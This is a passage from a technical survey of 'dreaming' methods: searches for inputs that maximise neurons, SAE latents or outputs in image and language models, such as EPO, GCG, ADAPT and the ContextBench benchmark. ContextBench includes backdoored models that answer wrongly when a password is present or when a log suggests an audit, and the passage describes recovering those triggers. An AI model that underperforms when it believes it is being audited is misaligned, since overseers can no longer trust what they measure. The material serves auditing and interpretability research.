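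### Pictures built from a codebook

The reverse experiment makes an image discrete. VQGAN is an image generator that represents a picture as a grid of codes, each drawn from a fixed codebook of vectors. Its encoder produces one vector for each place in the grid, a quantisation step replaces that vector with the nearest entry in the codebook,

z_q = argmin ‖z_k − z‖ over the entries z_k,

and a decoder turns the grid back into pixels. The codebook corresponds to a language model's table of embeddings, and the quantisation step is the same operation as projection onto the nearest token.

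*VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) draws pictures from text descriptions. The program decodes a grid of codes into a picture, measures how far CLIP's representation of the picture is from its representation of the description, and passes the gradient back to the vectors behind the codes. Rounding those vectors to the nearest codes would block the gradient, so the program skips that step on the backward pass, as PEZ does. After 400 steps, the result is usually a recognisable picture of what the text describes. Human raters scored from 1 to 5 how well the pictures for twelve descriptions matched the text. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6 and the best of three competing systems averaged 3.3, even though the competitors could submit the best of five attempts. No network's weights change, and Crowson and colleagues note that the method resembles DeepDream and older feature visualisation.

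This is evidence against the idea that gradient ascent fails whenever the input is discrete. The success is partly due to the decoder, which has learned to produce images and so supplies much of the realism that other methods need constraints to achieve. But the gradient still had to guide the search to codes that fit the description.

A likely reason is that the network's output changes only slightly when one code replaces another. The program moves a continuous vector along the gradient at the current code until the vector crosses into another code's cell. This works only if that gradient roughly predicts the effect of switching to a neighbouring code. A slightly wrong code would do little harm if the codes lie close together or if the decoder turns neighbouring codes into similar image patches. VQGAN's training favours such tolerance because the encoder, codebook and decoder learn together,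 and the decoder has to rebuild each picture from rounded vectors, so it learns to handle rounding errors. An ordinary language model always receives exact embeddings in training, so it doesn't have to learn to treat neighbouring tokens alike.

The decoder is also convolutional, so a wrong code mainly spoils one part of the picture, whereas a single wrong word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The program also averages the score over many randomly cropped, tilted, recoloured and noisy copies of the picture, because the gradient from a single copy is erratic. Averaging makes the target smoother and less dependent on any one code. A prompt has no obvious equivalent of a crop or a slight change of colour.

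Crowson and colleagues did not measure the distances between codes or the effect of a wrong code, so this explanation remains an inference. One could easily test it by replacing randomly chosen codes with their nearest neighbours in the codebook, recording how much the score drops, and doing the same with the tokens of a prompt.

How the search handles the codes also matters. An earlier version of the program optimised probabilities over the codebook for each grid position, much like a softmax mixture over tokens. It was slow, produced muddier pictures, and tended to commit to particular codes before the other constraints had taken effect. Relaxation can therefore lead to committing too early on images as well as on text, where Gumbel-softmax on BERT discarded "hands" too soon.

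### An image classifier explained in words

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) puts a discrete step in front of an image classifier, a network for which dreaming on pixels already works. It searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures that strongly activate the classifier. The optimiser changes only a soft prompt for BERT. BERT reads this prompt together with the words "a picture of a" and some blanks, and scores every token in its vocabulary for each blank. Gumbel-softmax picks one token per blank, a fixed table translates the tokens into CLIP's vocabulary, and Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, produces a picture from the encoded text. The gradient of the classifier's activation on that picture goes back through all these networks to the soft prompt.

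By the time the gradient reached the soft prompt, it was so small that the search slowed down or failed to converge. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a memory that stores, for each blank, the token with the best average result so far. A second loss term raises BERT's probability of choosing that token again.

The test of DEXTER covered 30 ImageNet classes, with 100 images per class, and measured how often the images activated the class. Prompts with several optimised words scored 75.4 with the memory and 11.8 without it. Single words scored 43.9 and 23.7. The class name alone scored 64.7. The best prompts beat it by about 11 points, but that lead is uncertain because results varied widely from class to class. The method may be more useful for neurons inside a network, which have no class name to use as a prompt. For the class "dog sled", DEXTER described the five most active features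 in one classifier, and none of them included a sled.

Carnemolla and colleagues attribute the memory's effect to its gradient's shorter path. But the memory also makes the method close to a token search. The program draws real words, tests them on the classifier and favours the best ones, which doesn't require the classifier's gradient. The researchers didn't run the memory without the long gradient, so it is unclear how much that gradient contributes. Its weakness isn't necessarily due to discreteness either, since it also has to pass through an image generator and two text models.

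DiffExplainer, an earlier, continuous alternative to DEXTER, optimises a soft prompt for the image generator directly. Carnemolla and colleagues gave up this easier search because a soft prompt cannot be read, and they wanted explanations in words. Waywardness shows why they couldn't convert a finished soft prompt into its nearest tokens. In a study, 100 participants compared each method's pictures with the parts of photographs the classifier attends to. They more often found a match in concept or context for DEXTER's pictures, and in shape, texture or colour for DiffExplainer's. Words may be poor at specifying textures. The comparison doesn't show how much the restriction to words lowers activation, because the activation test used captions of DiffExplainer's pictures in place of its soft prompts.

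### Recovering a prompt from all its activations

Discreteness can be harmless even in a language model if the target is informative enough. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts have different activations, and used this result to build SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations at every position in one layer. SIPIT works from left to right because later tokens don't affect a position's activations in models such as GPT-2. At each position, it runs the model with one candidate token after another until the activations match, using a gradient to choose which tokens to try first.

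For a prompt of 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about a million trials, although there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on 100 such prompts, 10 of which were random strings of tokens. SIPIT recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. The same algorithm with the candidates in random order also recovered everything but took 3,890 seconds, so the gradient made the search about 140 times as fast. PEZ recovered nothing in 6,133 seconds.

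SIPIT uses both gradients and discrete search, so its success over PEZ doesn't show that one is better than the other. It also doesn't show that PEZ failed because it moves continuous vectors. Słowikowski and Majewski also move a free embedding, but they work from left to right, as SIPIT does, and test candidates at the end. On 100 texts of ten tokens, their most thorough setting recovered 96% exactly and took 30.6 seconds per token. The published SIPIT code, which tests the nearest untried token at every step, recovered 100% and took 0.65 seconds per token. Testing real tokens early thus saved a lot of time, but the continuous search still recovered nearly every text. PEZ more likely failed because it doesn't split the problem by position and doesn't keep track of tokens it has already ruled out.

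Recovery has the same advantages over dreaming as reconstruction had on BERT. Its target is detailed, and a real text matches it exactly. The search can stop when it finds an exact match, whereas in dreaming nobody knows a neuron's maximum activation in advance. In GPT-2, recovery also splits into a separate problem for each position. Dreaming usually doesn't, because a neuron's activation usually depends on several tokens together, so the search can't settle the first token before it has found the others.

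These differences matter more than the vocabulary's size. In compressed versions of two larger models, SIPIT had to try only about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average before it found the right token, about 60 tokens for Mistral 7B and 270 for Llama 3.1 8B. With such a detailed target, the gradient is an excellent guide to tokens. According to the proof, the activations at the last position alone also identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. The search could no longer proceed one token at a time, even though the model and vocabulary would be the same.

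### Distance between codes and response between them

Under the earlier bound, projecting from a peak to a valid input at distance d lowers the target by at most (L/2)d². The drop is small if d is short, as it is for pixels, or if L is small because the target curves only slightly. VQGAN's codes may be further apart, in which case the decoder has to tolerate changes to its input well enough to keep L small. Soft prompts show that a language model's tokens often have neither a short d nor a small L. EmbedGrad's vectors changed a model's accuracy by 44 points without leaving the cells of their original tokens, while a pixel that stays within its cell moves by at most half a level.

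Tokens with close embeddings don't necessarily produce similar activations either. The embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of" are crowded together, which sometimes led Słowikowski and Majewski's search to the wrong word, but GPT-2's activations for these words still differed clearly. When every token was right, the total mismatch between the recovered and saved activations stayed around 10⁻¹¹. After a wrong token it jumped, and by the end of the text it was about ten orders of magnitude higher. That ratio exaggerates the effect, because a correct text leaves only numerical noise, but the jump was reliable enough to signal an error. However, the mismatch is measured over all the activations together, so a single neuron could still respond to both words in the same way.

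Discreteness is part of the explanation, because gradient ascent on the same model, when not restricted to tokens, reaches results that text found by the same kind of search does not. But discreteness alone does not explain the difficulty, since VQGAN-CLIP has a similar restriction and still finds good pictures. Dreaming on text is also harder because a language model's response can change sharply when one token replaces another, so the gradient at the first token is a poor guide to the response at the second. How sharply the response changes depends on the target, and a single neuron is probably among the worst targets.

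None of these experiments measured that change directly. A researcher could move one embedding in a straight line from a token to its neighbour, record the neuron's activation along the way, and repeat this for many neurons and tokens. If the activation mostly rose or fell steadily, better optimisers might make relaxation work. If it often peaked between tokens or stayed flat until the end, even a perfect optimiser would need to test real tokens.

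## Experiments with guided search over tokens

A token search uses the gradient only to list promising token swaps, whereas the relaxations use it to move the input itself. The program makes some of these swaps, runs the network on the resulting prompts and keeps the prompt that scores best. If the gradient wrongly predicts that a swap will help, the search wastes one forward pass, but the final activation is always one that real tokens produce.

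### From HotFlip to Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Ebrahimi and colleagues chose each change directly from the swap estimate. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, also tested candidate changes by running the model. They wanted to find out what BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, had learned in training, so they searched for a few extra tokens that would help the model fill in a blank correctly. For one position at a time, their program uses the gradient to shortlist k tokens (10 or 100 in the tests on film reviews), then runs k forward passes to choose which of them to keep.

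For film reviews, the search found the string "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With this prompt, RoBERTa judged 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. Guided search therefore worked on transformers in 2020, though it optimized for success at a task and produced gibberish prompts.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) came out of research on adversarial prompts in 2023. As Cardoso and colleagues describe it, the program starts from a random prompt and computes the swap estimate for every token at every position. It then picks swaps at random from the k best-scoring tokens, runs a forward pass on each changed prompt and continues from the best one.

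Sampling from a long shortlist protects the search against errors in the gradient's estimates. In the earlier worked example, a search that always took the token with the highest estimate would have picked the useless one. With a shortlist, the gradient only has to be accurate enough to get useful tokens onto the list.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Nothing in GCG favours readable text, so its prompts usually mix languages, punctuation and fragments of words. Thompson and colleagues extended it into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which maximises

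L_λ(t) = f(t) − λH(t).

Here t is the prompt, f the target and H the mean cross-entropy per token. The weight λ sets how much lower activation can be offset by better fluency. Lowering the cross-entropy by 0.1 makes up for losing one unit of activation when λ is 10, but only 0.01 units when λ is 0.1. The penalty applies to the same tokens that the network reads, so the search can't bypass it, as is possible with a soft prompt.

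The best λ depends on the neuron and on how much strangeness the researcher is willing to put up with, and neither is known in advance. EPO therefore maintains a population of M prompts, each judged by a different λ:

1. Start with M random prompts of n tokens.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of its objective, fluency term included, and shortlist the k best tokens at every position.
3. Make r children of each prompt. Each child differs from its parent at one random position, where it has a random token from that position's shortlist.
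4. Run the network on all M × r children to measure f and H.
5. For each value of λ, select the child with the highest L_λ.
6. Repeat from step 2 until T iterations have passed.

The same child can be selected under several values of λ and fill several places in the new population. When Thompson and colleagues required a different child for each place, the results were substantially worse. With M = 1 and λ = 0, the algorithm reduces to GCG.

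The target and the fluency term can come from different models if the models share a tokenizer. Using larger models for the fluency term made the dreams easier for people to understand but took more computation. The experiments below used Pythia 12B for both.

Each prompt had 12 tokens, and the other settings were M = 8, r = 32, k = 512 and T = 300. The eight values of λ were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. For each prompt, the program uses the gradient to narrow roughly 600,000 possible single swaps to a shortlist of 12 × 512 = 6,144, about 1% of the total, and tries 32 of them at random. Each iteration takes 8 backward passes and tests 256 candidates across the whole population.

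A full run tests 76,800 candidates and takes about 200 seconds on one graphics card, or two thirds of a second per iteration. It also computes 2,400 gradients, close to the 2,560 steps used for most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*. An image search needs only the gradients, while the text search also needs 32 forward passes per gradient to test which of its suggestions work.

The search still gets stuck, so EPO partly restarts every 30 iterations. It picks a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that is best under that λ, and discards the other seven. The population is much worse immediately after a restart, but ten iterations later it is typically better than before the restart at every level of fluency.

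### The price of fluency

The first experiments targeted the model's output. For a chosen word g, the target was

f(t) = m_g(t) − max m_i(t), over all tokens i other than g,

where m_i is the logit of token i as the next token. A positive value means that the model considers g the likeliest continuation. Thompson and colleagues rejected every prompt that contained the word itself, because the search otherwise tended to repeat it over and over.

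The table shows the prompts that two runs found for "dog". They form a Pareto frontier, meaning that no prompt is worse than another on both fluency and logit difference. The last three columns give L_λ for three of the eight weights, with the best value for each weight in bold.

| Prompt | Logit difference | Perplexity | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1.39 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | −1.58 | 72 | −2.01 | −7.53 | −44.35 |
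| the same, ending "startle your" | 0.97 | 91 | 0.52 | −5.30 | **−44.15** |
| the same, ending "rile your" | 1.13 | 94 | 0.68 | −5.18 | −44.30 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 | 2.71 | **−4.18** | −50.12 |
| the same, with "and" for "is" | 3.59 | 341 | 3.01 | −4.52 | −54.73 |
| a version with stray brackets and "standing" | 4.57 | 6,718 | **3.69** | −7.68 | −83.56 |
| "canine reading Bh triv", then stray symbols | 4.62 | 18,840 | 3.64 | −9.06 | −93.82 |

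Raising e to the power of the logit difference gives the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. "Dog" is about 100 times as probable as the runner-up after the last prompt and about 26 times as probable after the fourth. Lowering the perplexity from 18,840 to 208 thus reduces the ratio by a factor of about four, and "dog" remains by far the most probable token. The fourth prompt's perplexity is also well below the researchers' limit for plausible text, which is about 400.

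The most fluent prompts make sense as contexts for their targets. For example, "dog" is a plausible next word after an animal is said to "quickly startle your". For the target "grand", one run found "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", where "grand opening" would fit next. This prompt had a logit difference of 3.48 and a perplexity of 115, which is within one standard deviation of the mean for twelve-token slices of the Pile.

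With a random λ between 0.667 and 6, a restart would almost always keep one of the three prompts in the table with perplexities from 91 to 208. It would discard the gibberish, even though the gibberish has the highest logit difference, and the search would resume from a nearly readable prompt.

The seven prompts fall into two families, one about "animaux" (French for "animals") and one about a "canine". Cardoso and colleagues point out that EPO's selection quickly fills the population with minor variations of one prompt, because all the children compete in a single pool. Using eight values of λ therefore varies how fluent the prompts are, but doesn't give a researcher eight different ideas about what activates the target.

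Neurons inside the model are probably harder targets than its output logits. To avoid picking favourable cases, Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons, numbered 0 to 5, in layers spread through the network.

| Neuron | Highest activation with perplexity below 100 | Highest activation at any perplexity | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, neuron 0 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 39% |
| Layer 7, neuron 1 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 6% |
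| Layer 12, neuron 2 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 73% |
| Layer 17, neuron 3 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 84% |
| Layer 22, neuron 4 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 48% |
| Layer 27, neuron 5 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 66% |

Requiring fluent text lowers activation by very different amounts in different neurons, which is a good reason to use several values of λ. The reduction can also depend on the exact perplexity limit. With a limit of 100, the neuron in layer 7 looks almost inactive. But "The reason why Dadaab was created initially — the", which has a perplexity of 112, raises its activation to 1.98, nine times the highest value within the limit. The table doesn't show whether any of these activations is high for its neuron, which would require a comparison with dataset examples.

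The researchers reused the swap estimate to find which tokens in a dream matter. At each position, they tried 32 replacement tokens chosen by gradient and recorded how far the activation fell. If even the best replacement lowers the activation sharply, the neuron depends on that exact token. If only the worst replacement does so, the position matters but several tokens work there. In this test, the layer 2 neuron responded to the last few tokens of its prompt, while the neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier tokens.

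### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron in depth, neuron 5 in layer 10, which responds to "i.e." and "for example". They ran EPO on it 60 times from different random prompts. The table gives some of the results, with only the end of each prompt.

| End of the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "frequency, so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "path. ex. if" | 3.49 | 6.29 |
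| "the previous price (ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "email-address Exsample" | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| "Source (For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| "to a topic, for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| "reported alterations (* ejemplo" | 9.66 | 7.64 |
| "used number (so for example" | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| "KKril%). example," | 8.16 | 10.16 |

The neuron evidently responds to more than one string of characters. It tolerates several misspellings and recognises the Spanish word "ejemplo".

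From combinations such as "ie example, if", Thompson and colleagues infer that the neuron checks for several phrases and responds more strongly when more than one is present. This is plausible, but the dreams don't establish it. The two prompts with the highest activations consist of nonsense followed by ordinary wording ("example," in one and "so for example" in the other). Something in the nonsense must also have contributed, because the fluent prompt that ends in "so for example" scored lower. A fairer test would put one phrase, then two, into the same sentence and compare the activations. Dreaming supplied the hypothesis here, which is how Geirhos and colleagues recommend using it.

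The 60 runs also show that a single run is unreliable. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 when counting only prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. Phrases about examples account for most of this neuron's activations above 5, but not below, so a researcher whose only run reached 2.4 could easily have missed what the neuron does. In small image networks, by contrast, Erhan and colleagues found that the starting point usually made little difference.

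The researchers compared the dreams with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is typical of real text, dreams from the successful runs reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than anything in the corpus. At higher cross-entropies, their activations were well above the corpus maximum. The 60 runs together processed about 55 million tokens in candidate prompts, about a ninth of the number scanned from the Pile.

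Higher activations don't always make a neuron easier to understand, however. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, the top dataset example had an activation of 4.6, and dreaming exceeded that too. The dreams contained list markers such as "1:" and "2:", the word "depending", and technical words such as "nodal" and "subsystem". Thompson and colleagues could not find what these had in common, and unlike the "example" neuron, this one still responded to unrelated things at its highest activations.

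### Random directions in the residual stream

To measure the method on a larger and less selective set of targets, the researchers turned to the residual stream. This is the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds its own output to, and in Pythia 12B it has 5,120 entries. They chose a random direction v and maximised

f(t) = ((x(t) − μ)/σ) · v,

where x(t) is the residual stream at a given layer, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that put its entries on a common scale. They did this for 50 random directions in each of seven layers, 350 targets in all.

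Some directions are much easier to excite than others, so raw values would be hard to compare. The researchers therefore ran 1,024 prompts of random tokens for every direction and expressed each result as a z-score,

z = (a − μ_random)/σ_random.

Here a is the best alignment found, the highest value of f, and the other two terms are the mean and standard deviation of f over the random prompts. A z of 5 means the same degree of success whether the direction is easy or hard. The baselines for EPO were the random prompts themselves and a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile.

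Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO achieved the highest alignments and clearly beat random prompts in every layer, though it was less successful in the middle of the network. Random sampling could not practically replace the search. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a result 7.5 standard deviations above the mean, and estimate that random sampling would need around a trillion draws to match it. If the alignments follow a normal distribution, the number is closer to 30 trillion.

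When the researchers counted only dreams with a cross-entropy below 6, EPO lost its advantage over the corpus scan. The scan did slightly better, though the two sets of results were broadly similar. EPO's earlier lead had come from prompts that people would be unlikely to write. EPO could still produce fluent dreams, since the lowest cross-entropies among dreams within three standard deviations of the best alignment were distributed much like those of the Pile.

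This seems to conflict with the result for the "example" neuron, where dreams beat the corpus at equal fluency. One possible reason is that the neuron had 60 runs, and runs differ so much that the best of 60 is far better than a typical one. The targets also differ. A phrase such as "(ie example, if" combines things that a neuron responds to, whereas a random direction is an arbitrary mixture of whatever the layer represents, and there may be no coherent text that expresses it especially well. The comparison was also slightly unfair to EPO, because the cross-entropy limit applied only to the dreams. All real text counted as fluent, even though some slices of the Pile exceed the limit.

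The method also works with meaningful directions. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) uses EPO with a direction that represents a persona, a recognisable way of behaving. The target is the negative of the prompt's projection onto that direction, so the search finds fluent prompts that move the model's internal state away from the persona.

The Pythia experiments show that dreaming on a large language model is possible, for both its outputs and its internal activations, but not that it requires this kind of algorithm. Thompson and colleagues didn't run a relaxation on the same targets, and they leave comparisons with other methods to future work. They also didn't test a version of EPO that proposes swaps without the gradient. A scan of real text and a sample of random prompts are useful reference points, but they don't show how well another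 optimiser would have done in the same 200 seconds.

### Words made of two tokens

Swapping single tokens can miss a good pair of changes, as in the earlier "New York" example, and the fluency penalty makes this worse. Suppose a prompt contains "raspberries", which the tokenizer splits into "rasp" and "berries", and the neuron would respond more strongly to "calzone", split into "cal" and "zone". EPO changes only one token at a time, so it can reach "calzone" only through "calberries" or "raspzone". These aren't words, so they are far less fluent than the original, and they may not activate the neuron any better. Thompson and colleagues identify this as a common trap. Changing both tokens at once could improve both fluency and activation.

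The size of the obstacle depends on λ. If the broken word makes each of its two tokens 6 units more surprising, the mean cross-entropy of a twelve-token prompt rises by 1. With λ at 10, the prompt loses 10 points, more than almost any gain in activation could offset. With λ at 0.1, it loses only 0.1, so a small gain in activation would be enough to favor "calberries". If the second swap followed, the complete word could also win under the higher values of λ, because every child competes under all eight. The less fluent members of the population can therefore help the others get past the broken word.

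This route is unlikely to work, though. If "calberries" doesn't raise the activation, some other child will almost certainly score higher and the search will drop it. Even if it survives, the program still has to try "zone" in the right place. If the gradient puts that swap on the shortlist, it is one of 6,144 there, and each prompt has only 32 children per iteration. A single prompt would take 192 iterations on average to try it, but the search restarts every 30.

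With a smaller k, any given swap on the list would come up sooner. Thompson and colleagues found that this speeds up convergence but makes the prompts significantly less fluent. They suggest starting with a small k and increasing it during the run, so that the search first reaches a promising region quickly and then explores it widely. They had not tuned the settings systematically, and they warn that EPO fails to produce fluent text at all with bad settings. The values of λ also suit only targets on roughly the same scale as the cross-entropy. For a neuron whose activations run into the hundreds, even a λ of 10 would have little effect on the search.

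Other remedies change how the search moves between prompts. Thompson and colleagues propose letting it insert and delete tokens. They also propose averaging the gradient over several neighbouring prompts, which might make the estimate less dependent on any single prompt. Graham and colleagues argue that escaping such traps may require coordinated changes to several tokens, and they use a second language model to propose those changes.

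### From neurons to SAE latents

Thompson and colleagues recommended trying the method on SAE latents, which are more likely than neurons to respond to a single concept. Shabalin and colleagues tried this in 2024 with latents from GPT-2 Small and the 2-billion-parameter version of the first Gemma model. Cardoso and colleagues judge that the method transferred well and that the prompts it produced were moderately interpretable.

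The prompts mostly matched what the latents' dataset examples would suggest. Shabalin and colleagues had taken one latent to represent prohibition, but its prompts were mostly about meetings, which suggested a correction. In other cases, the prompts with the highest activations were uninformative. For example, the strongest prompts for a latent that responds to "quite" repeated the word many times, and the researchers had to look at weaker, more fluent prompts to see it in a sentence.

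They also looked for prompts that activate two latents at once. Adding the two activations a and b makes a poor target, because the search can raise one and ignore the other. They used

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10,

which rewards balance. Activations of 5 and 5 score 5,120, activations of 9 and 1 score about 3,260, and activations of 10 and 0 score only 10, although the sum is the same in all three cases. One pair consisted of a latent for legalisation and a latent for Wonder Woman. The search found prompts that activated both strongly, though neither as strongly as it could be activated alone, and only after the researchers had reduced the fluency penalty to almost nothing.

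For GPT-2, some dreams activated a latent more strongly than any dataset example did. But the dataset had only about 3 million tokens, less than a hundredth of the text that Thompson and colleagues scanned for the "example" neuron, so a larger one might well have contained a stronger example.

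## Benchmarks on sparse-autoencoder latents: how much the gradient helps and which search does best

Dreams for a handful of neurons or latents can show that token search is possible, but they are too few to show which search is best or how much the gradient contributes. Two groups have run several algorithms on larger samples of SAE latents, mainly from Gemma 2 2B. Graham and colleagues looked for fluent text that activates a latent, and Cardoso and colleagues looked for the highest activation regardless of fluency.

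### ContextBench

ContextBench, a benchmark built by Graham and colleagues, has 715 tasks. In 205 of them, the goal is to produce a fluent text that activates a given latent as strongly as possible. In another 500, the goal is to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that the model predicts a different word later. The last ten use models that misbehave when a hidden trigger is present, and the goal is to find the trigger. The texts are 10 to 100 tokens long.

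The latents come from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the detailed results cover only 102 latents, all from Gemma. The researchers picked these by hand from layer 15 upwards to vary how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to a single token or a whole passage. They left out latents active on more than 2% of tokens or on fewer than 0.001%.

Besides GCG and EPO, the researchers tested two extensions of EPO that can change many tokens at once, which might get the search past half-finished words such as "calberries". Every 50 iterations, EPO-Assist sends its current prompts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to generate new variations, which join the population and compete with the rest. GPT-4o is given only the prompts, with no description of the latent.

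EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. An ordinary language model predicts each token only from the ones before it. Every 15 iterations, the program freezes the quarter of the tokens on which the latent is most active. It also freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%, to preserve some of the grammar, and LLaDA rewrites the others, about 56% of the text on average. Graham and colleagues compare this to projecting the prompt back onto fluent text. Unlike projection onto the nearest tokens, the rewriting happens during the search, so EPO can still repair or discard a rewritten prompt that no longer activates the latent.

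### Scores for activation and fluency

The table gives the latent's average activation on texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, divided by its highest activation in a set of dataset examples. GPT-4o is also one of the methods compared. It received a published description of the latent and some dataset examples, and wrote a text itself.

| Method | Average score | 95% confidence interval | Latents with an acceptable text |
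|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 3.02–4.70 | 101 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 2.80–4.47 | 101 |
| EPO | 3.11 | 2.51–3.85 | 101 |
| GCG | 2.11 | 1.54–2.82 | 80 |
| Dataset examples | 0.85 | 0.50–1.49 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.36–0.53 | 75 |

Some of the values that the scores are divided by must be too low, because one dataset example scored 35 when none should score above 1. Win rates avoid this problem because they compare two methods on the same latent. EPO and its extensions each beat the dataset examples on about 95% of latents. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of latents, with a confidence interval from 50.5% to 69.6%. EPO-Assist beat plain EPO on 57%, but its confidence interval, 47% to 66%, includes 50%, so rewriting by GPT-4o may not help on this task.

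Thompson and colleagues had found no such lead over real text for random directions in Pythia once they required fluency. Their fluency limit was stricter (a cross-entropy of 6 instead of 9). A latent that represents one concept is also probably easier to express in a short text than an arbitrary direction.

Some dreams showed that a latent's description was misleading. The dataset examples for one latent suggested that it responds to present-day celebrities, but EPO activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. Another latent responds mostly to the number "1". Its published description suggested something else and misled GPT-4o, but the EPO searches found the number.

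The ranking depends on how the target is defined. In the table, each text's score is the activation on its most active token. When the researchers instead maximised the average activation over all tokens, GCG beat EPO on 68% of latents and both extensions on about 60%, even within the accepted range of fluency. This is possibly because repeating an activating word raises the average and also makes the text more predictable, so GCG can produce text in the accepted range without a fluency term.

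### When the target gives no partial credit

On the story tasks, GPT-4o beat EPO in 87.5% of cases, though it had the advantage of being given the target word. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO took the shortcut of putting the target word straight into the sentence 8 times, and EPO-Assist did so twice. In a story about a healthcare plan that experts might find "rash", EPO wrote about shingles and fever, which made "rash" likely in its medical sense.

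The hidden triggers were much harder to find. In three of the models, a password of one, two or three tokens makes the model answer science questions wrongly. EPO found the one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%, a difference of only about one success in the 50 attempts scored. Neither found a longer password. In this extreme case of the "New York" problem, the answers don't change until the whole password is present, so a search that changes one token at a time has nothing to guide it.

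Another model answers wrongly whenever a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. EPO never recovered this trigger when its target was the probability of wrong answers. Graham and colleagues then used examples of the trigger to train a linear probe, which finds a direction in the model's activations that marks the trigger's presence. When EPO targeted that direction instead, its prompts made the model answer wrongly nearly 100% of the time. The vocabulary and algorithm were unchanged, so the improvement came from the new target. An auditor wouldn't normally have the examples needed to train the probe.

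### Beam search without a gradient

All the searches in ContextBench with access to the model's internals use the gradient, so comparing them can't show how much the gradient contributes. Cardoso and colleagues included a search that doesn't use it, BEAST, which other researchers had developed for adversarial prompts. BEAST builds a prompt from left to right. It extends each partial prompt in its beam with several tokens drawn from the model's next-token predictions, measures the target for every extension, and keeps the best. One forward pass both scores a prompt and supplies the predictions for its next token.

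BEAST tests up to 40,960 candidates, using a beam of 128 prompts, 32 extensions of each and ten steps. The version of GCG in the comparison tests 9,600, using six prompts, 50 iterations and 32 candidates per prompt at each iteration. It also computes a gradient for every prompt at every iteration. BEAST tests about four times as many candidates as GCG, and they tend to be more fluent because the model generates them, but BEAST never changes an earlier token.

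A search that can only append tokens is at a particular disadvantage on SAE latents, because the tests measure the activation at the prompt's last token, and each added token becomes the one measured. If a latent responds to only one word, the search has to keep repeating that word, even when a better context before it would raise the activation further.

### How ADAPT works

ADAPT, the algorithm that Cardoso and colleagues describe in a preprint, starts with a modified beam search and then improves the results by swapping tokens:

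1. Begin with a large number of one-token prompts, 5,000 in the experiments, and run several separate beam searches. Each step either appends a likely token or inserts one in the middle.
2. Take the best prompts from any step of each search. Prompts from the same search form a group, and there are three groups.
3. At each of 25 iterations, choose at random between two ways of changing the prompts. One is GCG's method, which draws tokens from the 512 with the best swap estimates at a position. The other draws tokens from the model's predictions for that position.
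4. Make 32 changed versions of each prompt, run the model on all of them and score them.
5. Reserve two places for the best prompts of each group. Give the remaining places to the candidates that improve most on their own group's previous best, with a limit on how many any group can take.

The reserved places prevent variants of one early success from filling the population, which happens in EPO. The program keeps ten prompts before an iteration that uses the gradient and twenty before one that doesn't, because model-proposed swaps need no backward pass.

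ADAPT also penalises low fluency, but mostly late in the run. The score of a prompt t at iteration i is

f(t) − λᵢ max(0, H(t) − H₀), with λᵢ = λ_max / (1 + e^(−s(i − i_mid))).

H₀ is the cross-entropy below which a prompt gets no penalty. The weight λᵢ follows an S-shaped curve that reaches half its maximum at iteration i_mid and is steeper when s is larger. If the maximum weight is 3, a prompt whose cross-entropy exceeds H₀ by 2 eventually loses 6 points of activation, but very little at the beginning. The search can therefore find a prompt with high activation first and make it more readable later.

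### Results on 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues sampled 81 latents from each of six layers between the 3rd and the 25th. They used the three properties from ContextBench but calculated them automatically. For locality, for instance, they divided a latent's highest activation in each dataset example by the sum of its activations in that example, then averaged the results. Activations of 8, 1 and 1 on three tokens give 0.8, while three equal activations give 0.33. Sampling across all combinations of the properties kept the test from favouring easy latents.

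The benchmarks compared methods by activation ratio, which is the latent's activation on the dreamed prompt divided by its highest activation on any dataset example. A ratio above 1 means that the prompt activated the latent more strongly than anything in the dataset. The benchmarks also recorded where the prompt would rank among the top 15 dataset examples. The prompts were about ten tokens long, and a run took roughly 80 seconds on one graphics card.

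| Comparison | Latents on which the first method reached the higher activation |
|---|---|
| ADAPT against BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT against EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT against GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG against EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG against BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST against EPO | 50.2% |

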